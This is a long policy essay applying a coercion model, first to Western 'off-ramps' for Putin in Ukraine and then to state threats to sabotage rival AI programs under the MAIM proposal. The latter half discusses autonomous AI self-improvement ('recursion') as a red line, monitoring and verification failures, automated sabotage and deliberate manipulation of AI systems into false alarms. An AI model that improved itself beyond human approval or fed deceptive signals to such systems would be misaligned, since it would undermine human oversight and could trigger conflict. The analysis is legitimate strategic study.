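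The historian Timothy Snyder thought that Putin could create his own way out. IWM's *The Folly of "Off-Ramps"* (2022), published two days before Macron's interview, argued that Putin's power depends on controlling what Russians see on television. In February, Russian media had first called an invasion unthinkable and then inevitable. In 2015, when an earlier campaign in Ukraine fell short of its goals, they had switched overnight to covering Syria. So if Putin decided that he was losing, he could declare victory and change the subject. The Estonian prime minister, Kaja Kallas, likewise said that Putin was not in a corner, because he could go back to his own country.

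Suppose that c, the harm Russia's leaders would suffer by conceding, is 50 points, of which 15 are humiliation and 35 are material loss. If they can use television to remove 12 of the 15, c falls to 38, and a Western face-saving formula can remove only another 3. The limit in the original example was 40, so a target with this power would have conceded without help. On this reasoning, if Putin could save face at will and still did not leave, he had other reasons to stay. He may have wanted the land, thought he could still win, or feared what would happen to him afterwards.

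Timothy Snyder probably exaggerates the power of television. Soldiers' families know who has not come home, and generals and security officials, the people who could threaten Putin, don't depend on state television for news of the front. Snyder concedes that Putin might wait too long to declare victory and lose power as a result.

His argument is also a problem for Applebaum, who hoped that defeat would force Russians to reconsider their country's imperial ambitions. If Putin can present any defeat as a victory, and Russians believe him or pretend to, most of them will not reconsider those ambitions while he controls the broadcasts. Humiliation could have the effect she wanted only if the Russian public recognized it, and then Putin would have something to fear from it.

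Supporters of an off-ramp could fairly ask both of them how Putin would be defeated. Hoffman (2022), in *Dr. Frank Hoffman on "Defining and Securing Success in Ukraine"*, complained that people who insisted Putin must lose offered no workable way to defeat him and did not weigh the risks. Applebaum did suggest means, such as faster deliveries of long-range weapons and an oil and gas embargo. But even if Ukraine's army recaptured the whole country, Russia could keep firing missiles across the border until Putin or a successor decided to stop.

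### The annexations and the retreat from Kherson

Events that autumn tested some of these claims. On 21 September Putin announced that Russia would conscript men to fight in Ukraine. He said Russia would use "all the means at our disposal" if anyone threatened its territorial integrity, and added, "It's not a bluff," as Fortune (2022) reported. At the end of the month Russia annexed Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, four Ukrainian regions that its army only partly controlled.

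Glasser (2022), in *Vladimir Putin Doesn't Want Your Off-Ramp*, listed the annexation, the conscription and the nuclear threats and wrote that this was what a cornered Putin looked like. In June, Bremmer had predicted an annexation for the opposite reason, that Putin felt time was on his side. The timing fits Glasser better, because Bremmer expected Putin to conquer the Donbas first, and Putin instead annexed the regions while Ukraine was advancing. But the pressure on Putin came from Ukraine's army, and nothing suggests that kinder words from Western leaders would have relieved it.

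The annexations made it harder for Putin to retreat, in what looks like a textbook case of burning one's bridges. In August, leaving Kherson would have meant giving up a foreign city, but by October it would have meant abandoning what he had told Russians was part of their country. The annexations also seemed to extend his nuclear threat to the four regions, since under Russian law an attack on them was now an attack on Russia.

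Biden took the threat seriously. On 6 October, in his *Remarks at a Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee Reception* (2022), he told donors in New York that the world had not faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. He said his government was trying to work out where Putin could find an off-ramp without losing both face and significant power in Russia, but he made no offer. The next day the White House said the remark was not based on new intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden's nuclear 'Armageddon' warning raises questions about deterring Putin*. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Hails Jobs for Midterms; Putin Defeat Worries NATO* described similar unease among allies who wanted Ukraine to win but were less sure that they wanted Putin to lose.

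In November Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson, about six weeks after annexing it. The New York Review of Books called the retreat humiliating, which seems right. Russia did not use nuclear weapons and Putin stayed in power, even though no Western government had given him a way to save face.

So Putin could still retreat, although he had seemed to rule it out in September. As Reiter would expect, he had kept his freedom to back down, since the phrase "all the means at our disposal" did not commit him to any particular action. The retreat also supports Timothy Snyder and Kallas, at least on a small scale, since Putin found his own way out of a hopeless position.

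Russia's retreat from Kherson is weaker evidence about nuclear risk. Suppose someone considered two views equally likely, that each humiliating retreat carried a 20 percent chance of nuclear use and that each carried a 1 percent chance. After Russia left Kherson without using nuclear weapons, that person should lower the probability of the higher-risk view from 50 to 45 percent. If the earlier retreats from Kyiv and Kharkiv count as separate tests, it falls to about 35 percent, but they are not very good tests because Russia did not claim either place as its own. Someone who worried about escalation in October 2022 could therefore be a little less worried by December, but the retreat did not show that the earlier worry was unreasonable.

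Withdrawing from Kherson was also easier than ending the war would have been, because the troops could fight elsewhere and Russia kept its legal claim to the city. A year later, Applebaum (2023), in *Putin Wants the West to Give Up on Ukraine*, noted that Russia had withdrawn from half the territory it had occupied since the invasion, and that Putin had endured the humiliation. But he was still fighting for the other half, and a peace treaty might require him to sign away land he had declared Russian. The annexations may therefore have obstructed a negotiated settlement much more than they obstructed retreats.

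Western governments never offered Putin a detailed off-ramp in the spring, so no evidence can show how he would have responded to one. The claim that Macron's remark prolonged the war is equally hard to test. Putin already had ample reason to keep fighting before the interview, and nobody outside his circle knows how much attention he paid to it.

### Face, territory, sanctions and accountability

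The two sides often misunderstood each other because they used "off-ramp" and "humiliation" when discussing at least four different questions, which different people had the power to decide.

| Question | What Russia's leaders might want | Who could provide it | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | A way to describe withdrawal as a success | Mostly Putin himself | Lowers c |
| Territory | To keep some of the land | Ukraine | Lowers c by reducing the demand |
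| Sanctions relief | Confidence that sanctions will end if Russia complies | The governments that imposed them | Lowers q |
| Accountability | Safety from prosecution | Courts, and governments to some extent | Lowers q for individual leaders |

Macron was talking about letting Putin save face, but his critics mostly responded on other subjects. John Chipman, the head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, was talking about accountability when he called humiliation "a mild punishment for war crimes". Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, made a claim about military pressure when he wrote that Putin would negotiate only when his army could no longer advance, "humiliated or not". Applebaum's objection that a deal would reward Russia for invading applies to giving Russia territory, but not to a formula that lets Putin claim success while his army withdraws with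 nothing.

Letting an adversary save face is the easiest concession to make, but in 2022 it was probably the least useful. If Putin had withdrawn fully, Western leaders could have kept quiet while he told whatever story he liked about it, and Ukraine would have lost nothing.

Offering territory is different, because it makes compliance easier by letting the invader keep part of what it took. Other states would then see that the invasion had partly succeeded. Ukraine would also bear most of the loss, while its allies benefited from the lower risk of nuclear war. *Cutting a deal with Putin would serve the greater good*, a Star Tribune column from September 2022, argued that governments have to consider disappointing and even disgraceful outcomes if the alternative is a catastrophe. That position is coherent, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on whether giving way to one nuclear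 threat makes another threat more likely.

The debate paid too little attention to sanctions relief. Western governments had threatened and imposed heavy sanctions, so they needed Russia to believe that withdrawing would end them. Applebaum quoted two American statements that suggested otherwise. Biden had said in March that Putin "cannot remain in power", and his defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had said in April that he wanted to see Russia weakened. She regarded both as half-spoken truths. But a Russian leader who believed them would have expected the pressure to continue after a withdrawal, and so would have had less reason to withdraw. This matters a great deal if sanctions are supposed to persuade Russia to leave, though less if the plan is to defeat it by force.

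The possibility of prosecuting Putin raises Krcmaric's justice dilemma again. Zelensky and his allies had good reasons not to promise Putin safety from prosecution, but without that promise they should have expected him to fight harder to stay in power, because he was safest in office.

### From Macron's change of course to the talks of 2025

Macron's policy toward Russia changed gradually during 2022 and 2023. Minic (2024) gives three reasons in *La politique russe d'Emmanuel Macron*. Macron came to see that Russia's policy was radical and that he needed a tougher stance to influence it. He realised that he had deceived himself about his relationship with Putin. Most importantly, in Minic's view, he saw that his approach was damaging his plans for Europe and France's credibility there.

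This change is better evidence that the critics were right about Macron's diplomacy than that they were right about off-ramps, though people sometimes treat it as an admission of the latter. Minic's most important reason concerns France's allies, who would have distrusted Macron whether or not Putin could be persuaded. The other two reasons do bear on the argument about off-ramps, because they suggest Putin was not looking for the kind of exit Macron had in mind. Minic also thinks the earlier policy gave the Kremlin false hopes, which is close to what Bremmer feared.

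The United States later made much larger concessions. In February 2025 President Trump said he was pursuing a deal to end the war. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then called a return to Ukraine's pre-2014 borders "an unrealistic objective" and ruled out NATO membership for Ukraine. Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, point out that excluding Ukraine from NATO met a central Russian demand before formal negotiations had begun.

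Watling's objection fits this episode better than it fits Macron's remark. Hegseth gave away something Russia wanted and Ukraine's supporters could have traded for a concession, whereas Macron had offered only courtesy. Hegseth's statement about borders may have mattered less, since Russia presumably already doubted that Ukraine could recover Crimea. The negotiations stalled and later resumed, as Watling would have predicted, although talks to end wars also stall for many other reasons.

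Dill and colleagues tested something close to Applebaum's claim that no Ukrainian government could trade land for peace. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 2,580 people in the parts of Ukraine that Russia did not occupy. Each respondent chose between two strategies for continuing the war, four times. The researchers randomly varied how much land Ukraine would give up, who would govern it, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely a Russian nuclear strike was. Half of the respondents saw far higher deaths and nuclear risk than in a July 2022 survey, up to 160,000 military deaths in a year and a 45 percent chance of a nuclear strike.

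Respondents still rejected a government under Russian control. They were somewhat more willing than in 2022 to accept neutrality or the loss of territory, but giving up land still reduced support for a strategy more than the highest death tolls or the highest nuclear risk did. Raising the death tolls and nuclear risk in the survey did not significantly change the overall results. The evidence therefore still supported Applebaum's claim fairly well after nearly three years of war, though less strongly than when she made it.

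The survey covered recognising Crimea, alone or with Donetsk and Luhansk, as part of Russia, but not a ceasefire that left Russian troops in place without recognition. Some of the same people might tolerate such a ceasefire. The survey's version of neutrality was also premised on Russian forces withdrawing. Ukrainians may find it harder to sign land away than to stop fighting for it, much as Putin could abandon Kherson without renouncing Russia's claim to it.

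A ceasefire without recognition would spare both governments that signature, but Ukraine would need to believe that Russia would not use the pause to rearm and attack again. Applebaum expected Russia to do so. Schmitt, drawing on an earlier book by Dan Reiter about how wars end, argues that each side has to trust the other to keep the peace, and that Russia has far more to prove because it had already invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. He wanted Western governments to strengthen Ukraine's army before worrying about Russian feelings.

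## What does this mean for threats against a rival's AI program?

A government that threatened to sabotage a rival's AI program would probably find it easier to make the rival fear an attack than to convince it that stopping would prevent one. The government would struggle to define what the rival must not do and to detect whether the rival was doing it, and a rival that stopped might fall behind permanently. There is almost no record of this kind of threat, so most of the argument rests on inference from other crises.

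### What MAIM threatens and what it offers

The best-known plan for threats against a rival's AI program is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that a state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it would dominate every other state, including nuclear powers.

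The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states would sabotage a dangerous AI project before it succeeded, rather than retaliate afterward.

The plan tries to deter any state from bidding for AI dominance on its own. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs the next. Other states would respond by escalating from spying and covert interference to open attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks. They expect powerful states to make these threats anyway, and want to make the resulting standoff safer.

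To do that, they suggest that rivals tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. Rivals would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that it looked like preparation for a race. Finally, they would develop ways to inspect each other's computing.

The paper offers rather little to a state that stops. It calls on governments to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. This is an assurance in Pauly's sense, since a state that stayed within the limits could keep its civilian AI. The paper also mentions "negotiated benefit-sharing", which would be an inducement, but a target would want to know who would share what, and for how long.

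In the usual argument, China is the coercer and the United States is the target. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates it as three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will sabotage American projects to prevent this, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The United States would therefore have to decide whether it could trust a Chinese promise to leave its data centres alone.

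The nearest real case was a threat over the bombing of power plants, not over AI research. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. On 3 April an Iranian general threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The condition was clear, because the United States could spare the campus by leaving the power plants alone. Trump suspended the bombing four days later, but Iran was also blocking the Strait of Hormuz, so the threat to the campus may have made no difference.

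### Could a rival tell what would spare it?

A target can comply only if it knows what counts as compliance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, which everyone would recognise as crossing a line. A state could move toward superintelligence in small steps, none of which would look serious enough to justify an attack.

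Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion is a usable red line. They define a recursion as fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists people. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing its successors without human help.

That definition is better than a vague limit such as "human-level AI" because it describes an activity. But recent progress has made the boundary harder to find. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the models of Anthropic, an American AI company, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. So assisted research, which the red line permits, can already speed up progress a great deal. A company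 could hand a little more of the work to AI each month, and its own managers might struggle to say when the research became autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Although they haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, nobody has taken down the American power grid.

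The comparison offers limited reassurance because a government can easily stay far from the line by leaving the power grid alone, and gives up little by doing so. With AI, every large developer has commercial reasons to work as close to the line as it can. Ambiguity may discourage a state from approaching the line, but it also raises q, the chance of punishment after compliance, for a state already near it, which can't be sure that stopping today would be early enough. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they want continuing talks to clarify the line.

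Even a clear line would be of limited use if the coercer could not see whether the target had crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which China stockpiles chips for an ordinary national cloud service and the United States concludes that China is racing to build superintelligence.

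A small calculation shows how serious the second mistake could be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is attempting a recursion. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would raise an alarm 90 percent of the time if it were, and 10 percent of the time if it were not. The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

About two in three alarms would be false, even though the agencies are right nine times out of ten whether or not the rival is violating the ban. The numbers are invented, but the problem will arise whenever the forbidden conduct is rare and harmless conduct can look like it.

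Better inspection would help, but Arnold points out that an inspector who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it. Outsiders also struggle to publish what they find, even when a company invites them in. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Companies would presumably show a hostile government less than Anthropic showed METR.

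Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem of the race to superintelligence, and that states would spy on and misjudge each other even without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a threat works only if the target thinks the coercer can tell compliance from defiance. A state that has stopped may be unable to prove it, as Iraq found in 2003 when inspectors asked for weapons it had already destroyed.

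### When stopping is as bad as being attacked

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, as saying that a state that halts its AI development loses "essentially the same" thing as a state that is attacked, namely the program. A threatened state may as well continue and hope that the attack doesn't come.

The earlier inequality needs a small change to cover this. It assumed that punishment after a concession would do the full damage, D. Sabotage, however, destroys the very thing the coercer wants the target to give up, and the target cannot lose it twice. If c is the part that the target gives up by complying, an attack after compliance can take only the remainder, D − c. The target complies if:

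c + q × (D − c) < p × D

With D at 100, the chance of attack after defiance, p, has to be at least this high:

| What the target must give up | c | If q is 0.2 | If q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything an attack would destroy | 100 | No threat is enough | No threat is enough |
| All advanced AI, but an attack would also wreck other property | 80 | More than 84% | More than 90% |
| Only the recursion | 25 | More than 40% | More than 62.5% |

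The first row shows the RAND objection. If giving in means losing everything, even a certain attack gives the target no reason to give in. In the last row, the target keeps most of its AI if it complies, so it has something to protect and a much weaker threat can work. By this reasoning, the threat is usable only if the target may keep its civilian AI. The last row also depends most on q, because a state that keeps valuable data centres has more to lose if the coercer breaks its promise.

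The table leaves out the worst fear on either side, that the coercer will go on to build superintelligence itself. If falling behind for good meant a further loss of 300, a target that stopped alone would suffer that loss, and so would one whose program the coercer destroyed. That would raise c from 25 to 325 and D from 100 to 400. With q at 0.2, the target would comply only if p were above 85 percent, up from 40 percent, so a demand that looked modest would become nearly as hard to accept as a complete halt.

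Mutual restraint would remove most of that loss. If the coercer also gave up the recursion, and the target could verify it, neither would fall behind and the figure would return to 40 percent. MAIM is mutual in that each state threatens the other, but this doesn't mean both will stop. A state that is far ahead could use the threat to preserve its lead, which would give its rival a strong reason to continue in secret.

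Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the RAND objection by arguing that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Sabotage would slow the state down, and preparing for it would force the state to spend money on protection instead of research. That may be true, but it is a case for what Biddle calls brute force. A coercer that can keep breaking the program needs neither the target's agreement nor an off-ramp. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a coercer could keep doing so, since a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

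### Anonymous and continuous sabotage

A target should also be able to tell that punishment has stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear program, which included attacks during negotiations. They also observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when little is at stake. A compliant state should therefore expect to keep finding intruders in its networks, and it would have to guess whether they were checking its compliance or preparing an attack.

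The two sides disagree about whether a target must know who sabotaged it. Wildeford and Delaney list difficult attribution among the weaknesses of AI deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state whoever is responsible. Their point about p is fair, but anonymous sabotage does not lower q, because nobody can promise to end an attack they do not admit to making. Engineers may also suspect sabotage when a software fault causes a training run to fail. If accidents and unexplained attacks continue at the same rate after a state complies, it will reasonably conclude that complying made no difference.

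Covert sabotage does let the target give way without public humiliation. A government could cancel a project and blame technical problems. The coercer can get the same benefit by privately stating its demand and admitting to the sabotage, so that the target knows which government could end the sabotage.

MAIM also requires rivals to leave their AI programs exposed, which takes a good deal of trust. If a rival fortified its program and refused transparency despite milder warnings, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Yet a state that had given up on a recursion might still bury its data centres if it feared an attack based on bad intelligence. Asking it to stay exposed is like asking Czechoslovakia to give up its border fortifications.

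### Who would have to keep the promise

A coercer that promised to spare a compliant rival would have to restrain people it does not fully control. Pauly's remedies for spoilers apply here, but there are more potential spoilers than in most of his cases.

Other states can sabotage data centres too. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. If the United States satisfied China by limiting its own program, it would still have to worry about Russia, and China could not promise it safety from Russia. Likewise, the United States could not promise China safety from American allies.

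Mutual restraint would have to include the coercer's own companies. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how a temporary lead might become a durable one. A presidential promise that American companies could ignore would give China little evidence of restraint. A law with penalties would be better evidence, and an inspection inside the companies better still, but the companies would lose a great deal commercially by allowing it.

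A later government could also abandon the bargain, as Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A limit on AI would be even more vulnerable to this, because the temptation to break it grows over time. If both states paused their AI programs for three years while chips and algorithms improved, a new government could break the agreement and move faster than its predecessor could have. Agreements that let each side see the other's computing would help more than promises about intentions.

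*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions a more hopeful possibility, that advanced AI might itself enable states to make binding commitments and monitor agreements. If so, the tools for a trustworthy bargain could arrive at about the same time as the danger, and a state that has to decide before then can't rely on them.

### What the United States and China have offered each other

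Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI program to prevent superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and both states have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

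The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans to share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

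None of this is an off-ramp yet, because neither side has agreed to give anything up. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for safety coordination.

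The most substantial American pressure on China's AI program is economic. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that the meeting left open.

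If the purpose of the restrictions is to keep China behind, no Chinese concession on safety would end them. They may still be good policy, since they could slow a rival without its consent. But they don't give China a reason to avoid a recursion, and they may lead it to expect that any American limit on AI is part of the same effort. To use chip restrictions as coercion, the United States would have to tie some of them to particular conduct and say which ones it would lift. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a badly explained threat could persuade Chinese leaders that they are already in a race.

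### Would an offer look weak?

Chinese state media and commentators have already taken an American invitation as a sign of weakness, as critics of off-ramps would predict. When reports of the planned AI talks appeared in July 2026, they said the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

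That public commentary does not show what Xi thought. The commentators also had evidence of Chinese success that did not depend on the invitation. China attended the talks and agreed to the incident channel, although the channel was easy to accept. The episode shows that an offer can supply material for propaganda, but not that this one made China less willing to bargain.

In Washington, the bigger danger may be that accepting an offer looks weak. Wildeford and Delaney warn that if the United States negotiated under a Chinese threat of sabotage, people might describe it as giving in to blackmail, even if an agreement would serve American interests. This appearance of weakness is part of the target's c, and a coercer can reduce it by presenting the limits as a joint safety measure, as the September agreement already does. That would be unusually accurate for a face-saving description, because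 both governments have reason to fear losing control of an AI that is designing its own successors.

Allowing civilian AI should make a demand easier to accept without suggesting that the coercer is afraid. It sets a limit on the demand, as the American position on Berlin did. But the same chips can run a chatbot or conduct AI research, so a state that kept large civilian data centres could quickly return to a recursion, much as Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. The coercer would then have to choose between a narrow demand that is easy to accept but hard to verify, and a broad one that is easier to verify but the target will probably refuse.

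If the coercer shares the benefits of AI by handing over its best models or chips, it changes the balance of power, which Pauly warns against. Medicines and cheap energy would be safer to share, but the target would depend on the coercer to keep supplying them. A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, in defence of MAIM, argues that states fear the gap between their capabilities and a rival's more than the rival's absolute level, so even stealing a rival's model could count as a MAIM attack because it narrows the gap. By the same logic, a coercer that shared enough to keep the gap small would remove much of the target's reason to race. But it would also give up an advantage that many of its own citizens want, and a promise to share would be hard to reconcile with Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

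### How little time a target might have

Compellence needs a deadline, and the target needs enough time to meet it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. David Abecassis, a critic they respond to, thinks it could take days to weeks. In that case, a coercer that waited until the recursion began would have no time to issue an ultimatum, hear the reply and check whether the target had obeyed. It would have to set the trigger for its threat earlier, at conduct that looks more innocent, which would make false alarms more likely.

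In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Public models had reached time horizons of as much as 27 hours, mostly on software tasks.

Negotiations usually take longer than the horizon takes to double. Gaddafi renounced his weapons programs nine months after the invasion of Iraq. If the November pace held for nine months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The United States and Iran allowed themselves 60 days in June 2026, which turned out to be too few, and even in that time the horizon would grow by almost half.

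A longer time horizon does not mean that a recursion has started, and nobody knows what horizon would make one possible. But judging by the figures, any agreement limiting how capable a model may be could be out of date before officials sign it. Limits on activities, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human approval, should last longer. They would still need inspectors in place before a crisis, because a target can't build a verification system during an ultimatum.

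A first step might be a pause that both sides could start quickly and reverse if talks failed. The target would give up less than by dismantling anything, and the coercer could delay carrying out its threat while inspectors arrived. A target that expects an attack after the pause may refuse, as Iran refused a 45-day truce in 2026. The coercer would have to pause as well, and say what would happen when the pause ended.

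### Automatic sabotage and false alarms

If ministers may have too little time to decide, a government could be tempted to let a computer decide for them. Sabotage that began automatically when sensors detected a recursion would be the AI version of burning one's bridges. Wildeford and Delaney doubt the threat's credibility partly because China might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war that its own sabotage might start. Automation would address that doubt, because the computer would start the sabotage regardless of the risk.

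The target could also make a binding commitment. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States fortifies its data centres, hides its progress and commits itself in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotages its AI. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. If one state's sabotage and the other's retaliation were both automatic, neither could back down, and a faulty sensor could set off both.

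An automatic system also raises q, the chance that a rival is attacked despite complying. Suppose the system gives a false alarm in 2 percent of months and attacks after every alarm. Over three years, a rival that complied perfectly would face a 52 percent chance of attack. In the example where the rival gives up only the recursion, its expected loss from complying would be 25 + 0.52 × 75 = 64. If officials reviewed the alarms and caught nine out of ten false ones, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to about 7 percent and the expected loss to about 30.

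The review would probably weaken the threat a little. If officials also failed to act on one real alarm in five, p would fall from 1 to 0.8. The target would still comply, because it would expect to lose 80 by defying. It would also comply under the fully automatic system, where it would expect to lose 64 by complying and 100 by defying. But a state that expects to lose 64 even when it complies has a strong reason to look for a third choice, such as hiding its program or attacking first. Arnold describes how this could spiral, with each side planning to strike because it thinks the other is about to.

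An adversary might also set off a false alarm on purpose. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people can manipulate advanced AI systems, and a third country that wanted the two powers to fight could feed false signs of a recursion to a system that acted on them. They treat the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions, but Reiter's account of it does not support this. His evidence suggests that governments would hesitate to automate sabotage too. But he studied decisions that leaders could make in hours or days, and governments might be more willing to automate if a threat moved faster.

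Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If both governments keep to this, they have ruled out the most dangerous form of automatic retaliation. But they may not think it covers a cyberattack on a data centre, because a covert attack can do serious damage without looking like a major military operation.

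The new incident channel could catch some false alarms if a government that detected something suspicious used it to ask before acting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The second gap matters more, because a government that reported losing control of an AI project would give its rival the evidence that MAIM treats as grounds for sabotage. It might therefore keep quiet and try to fix the problem alone. Each side could make reporting safer by promising in advance not to attack a project that the other had reported and shut down, and by agreeing on how to check the shutdown.
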